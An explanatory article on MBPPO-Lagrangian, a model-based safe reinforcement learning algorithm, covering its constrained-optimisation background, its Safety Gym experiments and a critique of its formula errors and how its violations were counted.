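# MBPPO-Lagrangian: safe reinforcement learning with a learned model of the environment

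## What problem does MBPPO-Lagrangian address, and what does it build on?

MBPPO-Lagrangian (model-based PPO-Lagrangian) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a controller, such as the software that steers a robot, to do a task while keeping a separate measure of harm below a set limit. Most of the training takes place inside learned models of the environment, so that the controller needs fewer steps in the real one. Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022) introduced the algorithm at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*. Both worked at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where Jayant (2022) also submitted a thesis on safe exploration under Bhatnagar's supervision.

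In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Here the policy is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to increase total reward.

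An untrained network picks actions more or less at random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails about at the start of training and could hit people nearby. Most training happens in simulators, where this does no damage. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected that some settings, such as interaction between people and AI systems, would prove too complex to simulate well and that training would have to move into the real world. Every real-world step could cause harm, so the number of steps an algorithm needs affects safety as well as expense. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats sample efficiency (how few real steps an algorithm needs) and safety as the two fundamental barriers to training policies during deployment.

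### Reward, cost and the limit

The usual mathematical form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function R and the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to the next. A CMDP adds a cost function C, which assigns a number to each undesirable transition, and a cost limit d, which a human chooses. For a policy π the expected totals are:

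J^R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

J^C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over everything random in the process, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The problem is then:

maximise J^R(π) subject to J^C(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. The limit applies to average harm, so a feasible policy may still have some very bad episodes if there is little enough harm in the others, and any limit d above zero permits some harm. Stricter versions limit harm in the worst fraction of outcomes or in every state, but MBPPO-Lagrangian limits the average.

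A simpler approach would be to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event and run an ordinary algorithm. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can know before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues showed how narrow the usable range can be. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but spent far too much time outside the zone, while with a coefficient of 5 it rarely left the zone but never learned to earn any reward. Setting a limit on unsafe events avoids having to guess the penalty. In OpenAI's example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays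 a fine per collision, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

A standing criticism of this approach is that someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one gives an unsafe agent, so constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning reward functions from human data can learn cost functions too. They also conjecture, but do not test, that a learned rule such as "do not strike a human" would carry over between tasks better than a learned reward would. MBPPO-Lagrangian takes the cost function as given.

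### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, and it enters a single combined objective:

L(θ, λ) = J^R(π) − λ(J^C(π) − d)

The method looks for the policy that maximises L when λ takes whatever value makes L smallest:

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of L(θ, λ)

This has the same solution as the original problem. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without bound. If a policy stays below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where only the reward remains. The maximisation therefore picks the feasible policy with the highest reward.

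In practice training alternates between two small steps. The policy step moves the weights toward more reward and less cost, at the current price:

θ ← θ + η_θ (∇J^R − λ∇J^C)

The multiplier step then corrects the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J^C − d))

The symbols η_θ and η are step sizes. Suppose the limit is 25, λ is 1 and η is 0.05. A measured cost of 35 would raise λ to 1.5, giving cost 50% more weight in the next policy step. A measured cost of 15 would instead lower λ from 1 to 0.5.

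The multiplier step has a plus sign here, although Jayant and Bhatnagar print a minus sign. Taken literally, their formula would reduce the penalty for violations as the agent commits more of them. The minus sign looks like an algebra slip, because the preceding line of their derivation gives a plus sign, as do Achiam and colleagues and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page from a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

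The method comes with weak guarantees. For a neural network, solving the max-min problem exactly is computationally infeasible, so Jayant and Bhatnagar aim for a local solution. Achiam and colleagues also point out that policies may break the limit during training, and only the policy at convergence has to respect it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used control engineering to explain why the cost typically swings back and forth across the limit. The multiplier λ adds up past excesses, which makes it an integral controller, and such controllers react late. λ is still low while violations mount and still high after they have stopped. They damped the swings by adding terms for the current excess and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another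 controller for the same problem. MBPPO-Lagrangian uses the ordinary multiplier step, but with a stricter limit.

### PPO and PPO-Lagrangian

The policy step must estimate from experience which changes to the weights will help. MBPPO-Lagrangian does this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI developed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

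PPO works with advantages. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its result beats what the policy obtains on average from the same state; a second neural network, the critic, learns to predict that average. Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. The difficulty is that the advantages describe the policy that collected the data. After several updates on one batch the new policy may have moved far from the old one, and the estimates stop being reliable. PPO limits the movement with a clipped objective:

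L_clip(θ) = E[ min( rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ ) ]

Aₜ is the estimated advantage, and rₜ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so rₜ starts at 1. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making an action that worked out well more likely stops raising the objective once the action is 20% more likely than before. The minimum keeps the full penalty when a change lowers the objective. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or any other penalty on large changes averaged −0.39.

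PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues built in 2019, applies PPO to reward minus λ times cost. It has separate critics for reward and cost, which give two sets of advantages, and the multiplier step updates λ during training. Jayant and Bhatnagar's version uses the clipped formula to estimate both J^R and J^C. Because the formula takes a minimum, it can understate the unclipped value but never overstate it. This makes the reward estimate cautious, but understating cost can make the policy look safer than it is, a side effect they do not discuss.

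### Safety Gym and the 2019 results

Ray and colleagues released PPO-Lagrangian together with Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for measuring progress on safe exploration. Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joint controls. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a marked circle. It earns reward for moving closer and more on arrival, and then the goal moves to a new place. Hazards, which are circular areas the robot can pass through, are scattered over the floor. Each step inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1, and in the basic version of the task every other step has a cost of 0. The layout changes at random with every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorizing a route. The Button and Push tasks add other things to avoid, such as moving objects and pillars.

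The 2019 experiments set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5% of the robot's time. They compared PPO-Lagrangian with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at every update by solving an approximate version of the constrained problem in a small region around the current policy. In theory, each update can exceed the limit by only a bounded amount, and in the 2017 experiments CPO kept to the limit better than a Lagrangian-type method did.

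On Safety Gym, the order reversed. Ray and colleagues averaged results over 18 environments and scaled them so that PPO without a safety constraint scored 1 on both reward and excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian's excess cost was 0.026 and CPO's was 0.593. They attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the earlier ones. They used only three random seeds per environment and tuned the settings by hand, but *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) later reported a similar result, with CPO over the limit in all four of its tasks.

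PPO-Lagrangian gave up reward for safety. Its return averaged 0.24 of the unconstrained level overall and 0.0 with the Doggo robot, while CPO's averaged 0.784 overall. Both algorithms are still standard comparisons, as in *CSPO* (2026) and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026).

### Why learn a model?

A robot can do harm during training even if it stays within the limit. The 2019 runs with Point and Car lasted 10 million steps each, so a robot that exactly met the limit in every episode would still have spent 250,000 steps in unsafe states. An algorithm can therefore reduce harm by training in fewer steps, as well as by lowering the rate of unsafe steps.

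PPO-Lagrangian is poorly suited to that. It is model-free, so it learns only from real interaction, and on-policy, so each round of updates needs fresh data from the current policy. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes this approach as giving more stable updates but needing more samples. Ray and colleagues saw a basic limit in standard model-free methods that do not store and reuse past experience, which must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. They therefore singled out model-based methods as a promising direction.

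A model-based algorithm uses its real data to train a predictor of the environment, typically a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The algorithm can then train the policy on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions generated using the predictor. Collisions in these rollouts cause no real harm, and one batch of real data can support many imagined steps. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adds that imagined rollouts follow the current policy, whereas stored real data comes from older ones, so training concentrates on situations the current policy leads to.

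The saving depends on how accurate the predictions are. Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so errors accumulate along a rollout. If the model places a hazard slightly wrong, the predicted cost may be too low. λ then falls, and the policy moves toward behavior that breaks the cost limit in the real environment.

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) combined learned models with constrained training a year before MBPPO-Lagrangian, in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*. They trained an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and used CPO to improve the policy. They treated disagreement among the networks as a sign that the predictions were unreliable. The algorithm cut a rollout short once disagreement had built up along it, and it mixed in more real data when average disagreement was high. On three locomotion tasks with simulated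 "ant" and "half-cheetah" robots, it matched the performance of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The reduction in harm varied more. On one ant task, MBPPO-Lagrangian accumulated a cost of about 18,000 before it reached a feasible policy of a given quality, compared with 422,000 for PPO-Lagrangian and 527,000 for CPO. On the half-cheetah task, it accumulated 58,000, compared with 515,000 for PPO-Lagrangian and 100,000 for CPO, so CPO's cost was less than twice as high. These are averages over four runs of MBPPO-Lagrangian and two of each other algorithm. MBPPO-Lagrangian also kept to the limit slightly less well during training than the model-free methods did, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to poor advantage estimates early on.

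Jayant and Bhatnagar do not cite Zanger and colleagues, but they discuss a 2020 method by Liu and colleagues that learns both the dynamics and the cost. That method begins by collecting many episodes with a random policy, which a safe method should avoid doing in the real world. MBPPO-Lagrangian combines PPO-Lagrangian with the idea of training on an ensemble, which comes from earlier work without safety limits. PPO-Lagrangian is simpler to implement than CPO and had been better at keeping costs down on Safety Gym.

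Zanger and colleagues reported that their 2021 method performed poorly on Safety Gym in preliminary experiments, and they called this its main limitation. They blamed the robots' incomplete view of their surroundings and strong correlations between the state variables. Jayant and Bhatnagar tested MBPPO-Lagrangian on the same benchmark, but with modified state representations that make the environment easier for a model to learn.

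## How does the algorithm work, step by step?

MBPPO-Lagrangian has two nested loops. The outer loop collects data in the real environment and trains the models on it. The inner loop runs PPO-Lagrangian on imagined rollouts until a test suggests that the policy has stopped improving, and then the outer loop starts again with the new policy. Jayant and Bhatnagar set this out as Algorithm 1, which amounts to six steps:

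1. Run the current policy in the real environment for several episodes, recording each state, action and next state.
2. Train eight neural networks on these records to predict the next state.
3. Generate imagined rollouts of 80 steps with the networks.
4. Add up the cost in the rollouts and update λ.
5. Estimate advantages, then take several gradient steps on the policy and its two critics.
6. Count the models in which the new policy earns more reward than the old one. If there are enough of them, go back to step 3. Otherwise go back to step 1.

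The main settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of a real episode (T) | 750 steps |
| Length of an imagined rollout (H) | 80 steps |
| Ensemble | 8 networks, each with four hidden layers of 200 units |
| Policy and critics | two hidden layers of 64 units each |
| Real data | 90% for training the models, 10% for validation |
| Learning rates | 0.0003 (policy), 0.001 (critics), 0.05 (λ) |
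| Initial λ | 1 |
| Discount factor (γ) | 0.99 |
| Cost limit (d) | 18 |
| β | 0.02 |
| Performance ratio threshold | 66% |

The cost limit is roughly the 2019 benchmark's limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, scaled down to the shorter episode.

### Training the ensemble

The first batch of real data comes from an untrained policy, so the algorithm still begins with some random and possibly harmful behavior, which it can reduce only after this batch.

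Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with a mean and a variance for every component of the state. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the network gave high probability to what actually happened. Leaving out constants, the loss for network i is:

L(αᵢ) = Σₜ [ (μᵢ − sₜ₊₁)ᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ (μᵢ − sₜ₊₁) + log |Vᵢ| ]

Here αᵢ are the network's weights, and μᵢ and Vᵢ are the mean and the diagonal covariance matrix that it predicts from sₜ and aₜ. The first term is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so an error raises the loss more when the predicted variance is small. The second term rises with the variance, which keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. Suppose the prediction for one component is off by 0.2. The loss is −0.61 if the predicted variance was 0.01, −2.22 if it was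 0.04 and −1.58 if it was 0.16. The loss is lowest at 0.04 because that is the square of the error.

This design comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), which separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as sensor noise, and more data does not remove it. A network represents this kind with its predicted variance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would vanish with unlimited data. A single network's variance does not capture it. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data, so a network may predict a low variance even when its prediction is badly wrong.

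The ensemble accounts for uncertainty caused by limited data. Its networks start from different random weights, and they tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. Chua and colleagues also gave each network its own random resample of the data and found five networks sufficient. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, compared one model with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 and found that performance kept improving with size, most noticeably on the harder tasks. Larger ensembles need more memory and computation.

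### Generating imagined rollouts

A rollout starts from a state drawn from the real environment's starting states. At each of its 80 steps, the policy picks an action, and the algorithm picks one of the eight networks at random and samples the next state from that network's Gaussian.

The random choice also comes from Kurutach and colleagues, whose algorithm, ME-TRPO, has no safety constraint. They found that a policy trained on a single model tends toward rarely visited states where the model's errors make the predicted reward too high. With a simulated swimming robot, predicted reward rose during policy training while real reward fell. Switching models at every step makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one model's errors. The policy could still overfit when they used the mean or median prediction, or kept one model for a whole rollout. Random switching was the most robust choice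 across their tasks.

MBPPO-Lagrangian averages over the models' disagreement, so switching between models does not make its cost estimate cautious. Its safety margin comes from β instead. If two of the eight models predict that a move ends in a hazard and six predict that it does not, the move has an average cost of 0.25. The planner in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) would count it as 1, because it uses the highest cost that any model predicts at each step. Safe-LOOP, the safe planner in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020), similarly requires the whole planned sequence to meet the limit under the model that predicts the highest cost. It is the main model-based baseline in the MBPPO-Lagrangian experiments.

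The rollouts are short because prediction errors build up from step to step. Sikchi and colleagues derived a worst-case bound for planning with a learned model, in which the error in reward grows with the sum:

ε Σₜ γᵗ t, for t from 0 to H − 1

Here ε is the model's error in a single step, and the factor t reflects how earlier errors accumulate. With γ = 0.99, the sum multiplying ε is about 1,890 for 80 steps and about 9,850 for 750 steps. Full-length rollouts would allow about five times as much error, even though discounting gives the late steps little weight.

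### Does the agent know the reward and cost functions?

The networks predict only states. In Jayant and Bhatnagar's formulation, the known functions R and C assign reward and cost to each predicted state, so the agent doesn't have to learn them. The networks' training data contains states and actions but no rewards or costs, and no step of Algorithm 1 trains a predictor for either.

This is only possible if the state contains the necessary information. Safety Gym's standard observations include simulated lidar readings, which show roughly how near the closest hazard is in each direction. Jayant and Bhatnagar used modified states like those in earlier model-based work. In *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning and Empirical Analysis of Safety via Attribution*, Jayant also assumes that the state holds meaningful information about hazards and the goal, to calculate which features drive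 each action.

One example of such scoring is a wrapper for model-based algorithms in OmniSafe (2023). The state lists the coordinates of every hazard relative to the robot. A fixed formula computes the distances and returns a cost of 1 if any of them is 0.2 or less. The formula needs no learning, but small prediction errors near the edge of a hazard can change its result. If the true distance is 0.19 and the predicted one is 0.21, the formula returns a cost of 0 and the rollout does not include the violation.

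Liu and colleagues studied the harder problem in which the agent must also learn the cost. They argue that with lidar or camera input, it is hard to specify which observations are unsafe. They trained a classifier on recorded violations and had to limit the proportion of safe examples, because a classifier that labelled everything safe would be right most of the time. MBPPO-Lagrangian avoids this difficulty because it is given the cost function. This also gives it an advantage over model-free PPO-Lagrangian, which learns about costs only by incurring them, and part of any saving in real steps may come from that advantage. A robot that had to recognise hazards from raw sensor data could not count on the same saving.

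### Updating λ, the policy and the critics

After scoring the rollouts, the algorithm updates λ once and then takes several PPO steps using the new value. It computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, a standard method that combines the critic's prediction errors over many steps and gives later ones less weight. Kurutach and colleagues had obtained their best results with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. Jayant and Bhatnagar chose PPO because TRPO needs an extra matrix approximation and the Lagrangian versions of the two perform similarly on Safety Gym.

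In the first pass after each round of data collection, the policy trains on 5% real and 95% imagined data, which makes some use of the newly collected real data. Later passes use only imagined data because the real data then comes from an older version of the policy.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off that model data is easy to generate but biased. In their theoretical analysis, using real data from older policies was better than using model data from the current policy, but they considered that analysis too pessimistic in practice.

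### The performance ratio

The inner loop needs a stopping rule, because a policy that trains for too long on imperfect models will start to exploit their errors. Testing every update in the real environment would use up the steps that the algorithm is meant to save. MBPPO-Lagrangian therefore takes over ME-TRPO's performance ratio:

PR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ ζ(αᵢ, θ_new) > ζ(αᵢ, θ_old) ]

The term ζ(αᵢ, θ) is the discounted reward that policy θ earns in model i. The bracket is 1 if the new policy does better in that model and 0 otherwise. Jayant and Bhatnagar train eight models and compute the ratio over the six with the lowest validation error. They set the threshold at 66%, so the policy must improve in at least four of the six.

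ME-TRPO used a 70% threshold, checked after every five gradient updates, and allowed a few failed checks before stopping. Kurutach and colleagues also tried replacing the check with the policy's true performance, which a real application would not know. This stopped training too early, so the policy explored little and the models had poor data to learn from. The ensemble check worked well across their tasks.

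Cost affects training through λ, but the ratio used to decide when to stop relying on the models compares only reward, which is an obvious gap in a safety algorithm. The check can pass an update that earns more reward by crossing a hazard, and it can reject one that gives up some reward to avoid hazards, even though a rising λ is meant to encourage that. After a rejection, the algorithm would go back to collecting data in the real environment with a policy that may still be over the cost limit.

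The printed formula also sums reward over T steps, the length of a full episode, rather than the 80 steps used in training. With γ = 0.99, about 45% of the total weight falls after step 80, where the predictions are least reliable.

### Why short rollouts understate cost

A robot that spends 18 of an episode's 750 steps in hazards is exactly at the limit. If those steps are spread evenly, an 80-step rollout contains only about two of them. Comparing 2 with the limit of 18 would make the policy look very safe, so λ would fall toward zero and the real robot would go over the limit.

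The natural correction is to shrink the limit in proportion to the rollout, to 18 × 80/750 = 1.92. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that this still led to violations, and blamed errors in the learned models. They replaced the ratio H/T, about 0.107, with a smaller factor β that the user chooses. With the sign corrected, the update is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J^C − βd))

At β = 0.02 the limit becomes 0.36. Suppose that the rollouts have an average cost of 1.2, λ is 1 and the step size η is 0.05:

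- Proportional limit: λ = 1 + 0.05 × (1.2 − 1.92) = 0.964
- Limit with β = 0.02: λ = 1 + 0.05 × (1.2 − 0.36) = 1.042

The same rollouts lower the penalty on cost in the first case and raise it in the second. If the models are accurate, a cost of 1.2 in 80 steps corresponds to 11.25 in a full episode, well within the limit. β raises the penalty anyway, to leave a margin for costs the models fail to predict.

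Discounting is a second reason why the proportional limit is too loose. Algorithm 1 multiplies the cost at step p by γᵖ before adding it to the total. A robot exactly at the limit has an average cost of 0.024 per step, which comes to 1.92 over 80 steps without discounting but only 1.31 with it. Even with a perfect model, the estimated cost of a policy somewhat over the real limit would therefore fall below the proportional limit. β corrects for this as well as for model error.

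Rollouts also cover only the first 80 steps after a starting state. This may matter little in the Goal tasks, since the robot keeps getting new goals and later parts of an episode resemble earlier ones. In a task where danger arises only after those 80 steps, the rollouts would contain no cost to compare with the limit, so no value of β would help.

Jayant and Bhatnagar varied β in three environments. In PointGoal, the Safety Gym task with the Point robot, a smaller β reduced cost, but too small a value also left the policy with little reward. The trend was similar in CarGoal, the version with the Car robot, and in RC-Car, where a simulated car must drive around a circle at a target speed and incurs a cost for leaving the permitted area. Jayant and Bhatnagar attribute the loss of reward to more pessimistic exploration.

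The user must find a suitable β by trial. In the instructions for their code, Jayant and Bhatnagar set it to 0.02 for two similar tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, but they give no rule for choosing it for a new task. Each value tried on a real robot would need its own training run, with its own unsafe steps, and this could use up much of what the model saves. β also adds to the tuning that Lagrangian methods already need. OmniSafe warns that these methods are sensitive to the initial λ and its learning rate, and that high values can reduce reward while low ones can lead to violations.

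Other researchers avoid a fixed factor. Sikchi and colleagues add a learned value function at the end of each rollout to estimate the reward still to come. Jayant and Bhatnagar object that this relies on one more approximation. MBPPO-Lagrangian has a critic for future cost, but Algorithm 1 does not use it to estimate the cost of the missing 670 steps when it updates λ. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty that depends on the model's uncertainty and adapts during training.

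### Errors in the formulas and missing guarantees

The misprinted minus sign in the multiplier step appears in equation 11 and in equation 26, which introduces β. In the example above, where the cost was too high, the printed version would lower λ from 1 to 0.958 instead of raising it. The experiments suggest that the code has the correct sign. With a minus sign, a smaller β would lower λ faster and raise the cost, but Jayant and Bhatnagar observed that a smaller β reduced the cost.

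The paper also makes a smaller mistake in the advantages, where it omits γ from the one-step prediction error. The prediction error should be the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Equation 14, which defines the same quantity, includes γ.

The clipped cost objective is a more serious problem, because it is a flaw in the method as stated and not a misprint. PPO takes the minimum of a clipped and an unclipped term, which is a cautious choice for reward but can understate cost. The cautious choice for cost is the maximum. Suppose an action has a cost advantage of +1, meaning it causes more harm than average, and the update has made it 1.5 times as likely. With ε = 0.2, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum understates the added cost. The minimum also stays at 1.2 when the probability changes slightly, so the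 cost term provides no gradient to make the action less likely again. Nor does the minimum limit how much less likely an update can make a costly action, although clipping is meant to limit such changes. The flaw affects only the policy step, because λ depends on the summed cost of the rollouts.

No theorem shows that the final policy will meet the limit, or that every policy during training will. Jayant and Bhatnagar marked the theory questions in the NeurIPS checklist as not applicable. They assume the usual convergence conditions for this type of algorithm, which require the step sizes to shrink over time so that their squares have a finite sum. The learning rates they list are fixed, which would not satisfy that condition. Even a proof of convergence inside the learned models would not show how far the models' costs differ from the real ones.

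## Does it learn from fewer real steps, and at what price?

Jayant and Bhatnagar report that MBPPO-Lagrangian needed 450,000 real steps to earn the reward that PPO-Lagrangian reached after about 2 million. It took much more computing time, however, and it failed with Safety Gym's four-legged robot. "Real" steps here are steps in the Safety Gym simulator rather than steps predicted by the learned models, and the experiments used no physical robot.

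### The test tasks

The main experiments used the PointGoal and CarGoal tasks. Each run lasted 450,000 steps, or 600 episodes of 750 steps. Jayant and Bhatnagar ran every algorithm with eight random seeds, twice as many as an earlier benchmark of model-based algorithms used. The cost limit of 18 allows a robot to spend 2.4% of its steps in hazards.

They changed the tasks in several ways, including modifying the states. In *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, one of the two papers they cite for the modified states, the state has 26 components: readings from the robot's motion sensors, lidar readings for the obstacles, and the location of the goal. The standard tasks provide lidar readings for the goal instead of its location, according to the *Goal* documentation page of Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym.

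This change could matter a great deal, because Zanger and colleagues attributed their method's poor results on Safety Gym to the standard observations. Jayant and Bhatnagar report no run with the standard states, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also do not say whether the model-free algorithms received the modified states.

Jayant and Bhatnagar increased the number of hazards from 10 to 15, which they present as making the tasks harder. According to the instructions for their code, they also removed the ten vases, which are objects the robot can knock into. Removing the vases makes the tasks easier in two ways. The robot has 15 things to avoid instead of 20, since in the standard version it also incurs a cost for touching a vase or setting it moving. The learned models also don't have to predict how a vase moves when the robot hits it.

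The tasks were probably modified versions of PointGoal2 and CarGoal2, which are named in the code's instructions, although the paper's appendix lists PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. The number in each name is the difficulty level. Safety-Gymnasium lists 8 hazards at level 1 and 10 at level 2, so an increase "from 10 to 15" fits level 2. Because the modified tasks match neither level, their scores are not directly comparable with published scores for the standard versions.

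### The rival algorithms

Jayant and Bhatnagar compared MBPPO-Lagrangian with four algorithms. PPO without a constraint shows how much reward a robot can earn if it ignores hazards. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are the model-free safe algorithms from the 2019 benchmark. Safe-LOOP also learns a model, but uses it to plan while the robot is acting. They used the published code for the three safe algorithms and gave all four baselines neural networks the same size as MBPPO-Lagrangian's.

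At each decision, safe-LOOP goes through the following steps:

1. Propose 100 sequences of eight actions, based partly on a trained policy and mostly on the plan left over from the previous decision.
2. Simulate each sequence four times in every model of the ensemble.
3. Average the predicted rewards, and add a value function's estimate of the reward that would follow the last action. For cost, take the highest total from any simulation.
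4. Discard the sequences that exceed the cost limit and move the proposals toward the best of the rest. If too few sequences are safe, move toward those with the lowest cost instead.
5. Repeat the process eight times, then carry out only the first action of the resulting plan.

The value function comes from soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm that learns from stored experience. With the original ensemble of five networks, planning with these settings requires 128,000 predictions to choose a single action.

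Safe-LOOP also has a different safety target, which is zero predicted cost within its eight planned actions. Jayant and Bhatnagar left that setting unchanged, so the limit of 18 does not affect its decisions. Sikchi and colleagues had recognised that this makes comparisons difficult. In their own Safety Gym tests, they first measured the cost that safe-LOOP settled at, which was below 10 per episode, and then set that figure as the limit for the other algorithms. Under those conditions, safe-LOOP earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian and learned much faster.

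### Reward and sample efficiency

In Jayant and Bhatnagar's experiments, MBPPO-Lagrangian matched PPO-Lagrangian's final reward and exceeded safe-LOOP's. This implies that PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded safe-LOOP, the reverse of what Sikchi and colleagues had found. The looser cost limit of 18 is a likely reason, because it allowed the Lagrangian algorithms to incur more cost in exchange for reward, while safe-LOOP still had a target of zero. The limit may not explain the whole difference, since safe-LOOP and MBPPO-Lagrangian accumulated similar numbers of violations during training. The two papers also used different tasks.

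MBPPO-Lagrangian's final policies met the cost limit in both tasks, and it kept to the limit better than CPO did. Jayant and Bhatnagar put its sample efficiency at 3 to 4 times that of PPO-Lagrangian. They report 450,000 steps for MBPPO-Lagrangian and about 2 million for PPO-Lagrangian, which is a slightly higher ratio of 4.4. Their running times support the 2 million figure, since PPO-Lagrangian took 188 seconds for 450,000 steps and 849 seconds to converge, or 2.03 million steps if its speed was constant.

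Most of this evidence appears only in plots. The paper has no table of final scores for the PointGoal and CarGoal reward and cost curves, or for the charts that combine the two tasks and show 95% confidence intervals. The only related numbers it gives are the unconstrained PPO values used to scale those charts, which are 200,000 violations and a reward of 20. Readers can see that MBPPO-Lagrangian's reward curve reaches PPO-Lagrangian's final level, but they cannot calculate how close the match is or check the claimed reduction in violations exactly.

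On a third task, RC-Car, MBPPO-Lagrangian and safe-LOOP performed similarly with a cost limit of 5, although safe-LOOP's results varied more between runs. The simulated car's state is only six numbers, which describe its position and how that position is changing, and the algorithm controls its throttle and steering. This test was smaller, with five seeds and 150,000 steps, because safe-LOOP was slow to run. The evidence that MBPPO-Lagrangian earns more reward than safe-LOOP therefore comes from the two Safety Gym tasks.

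### Where does the reduction in violations come from?

Jayant and Bhatnagar state that MBPPO-Lagrangian reduced cumulative violations by about 60% compared with PPO-Lagrangian. A violation here is a step with a cost of 1, and they count violations until each algorithm converges. The total therefore depends on two things:

violations = real steps until convergence × share of those steps in a hazard

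MBPPO-Lagrangian seems to have had more violations per step than PPO-Lagrangian. It reportedly had 60% fewer violations in total, but it converged in a quarter to a third as many steps, so its average rate was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high. If the same share of its steps had been in hazards as of PPO-Lagrangian's, it would have had 67% to 75% fewer violations.

This inference relies on rounded numbers. If the true reduction were 65% and the speedup threefold, the two rates would be almost equal. Even so, the reduction appears to come from shorter training rather than safer steps.

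A higher average rate does not mean that MBPPO-Lagrangian was more dangerous at the same stage of learning. Both algorithms start with untrained policies, and the violations from that early period make up a larger share of a short run. Suppose each robot commits 10,000 violations beyond what the limit allows before it learns to meet the limit, and otherwise spends exactly 2.4% of its steps in hazards:

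| | PPO-Lagrangian | MBPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps | 2,000,000 | 450,000 |
| Violations at the limit | 48,000 | 10,800 |
| Extra violations early on | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 58,000 | 20,800 |
| Share of steps in hazards | 2.9% | 4.6% |

The total falls by 64%, close to the reported figure, although the average rate is 1.6 times as high. In this invented case, the model only shortens the period after early exploration, when PPO-Lagrangian already meets the limit but is still improving its reward. It does not make early exploration safer.

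Training in fewer steps means less harm if the robot stops once it has learned the task. If it then goes to work at the cost limit, it continues to enter hazards at the permitted rate. Over the 1.55 million steps that PPO-Lagrangian would still have spent training, the robot would add another 37,200 violations, though it would be doing useful work.

Ray and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms by cost rate, the average cost per step over the whole of training, so that an algorithm does not score better merely by stopping earlier. On the rounded figures, MBPPO-Lagrangian would have a somewhat higher cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison would be fairer over an equal number of steps, because a short run gives the dangerous early period more weight. Jayant and Bhatnagar do not report cost rates. They also do not define when they consider an algorithm to have converged, and the choice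 of that point affects every count of violations.

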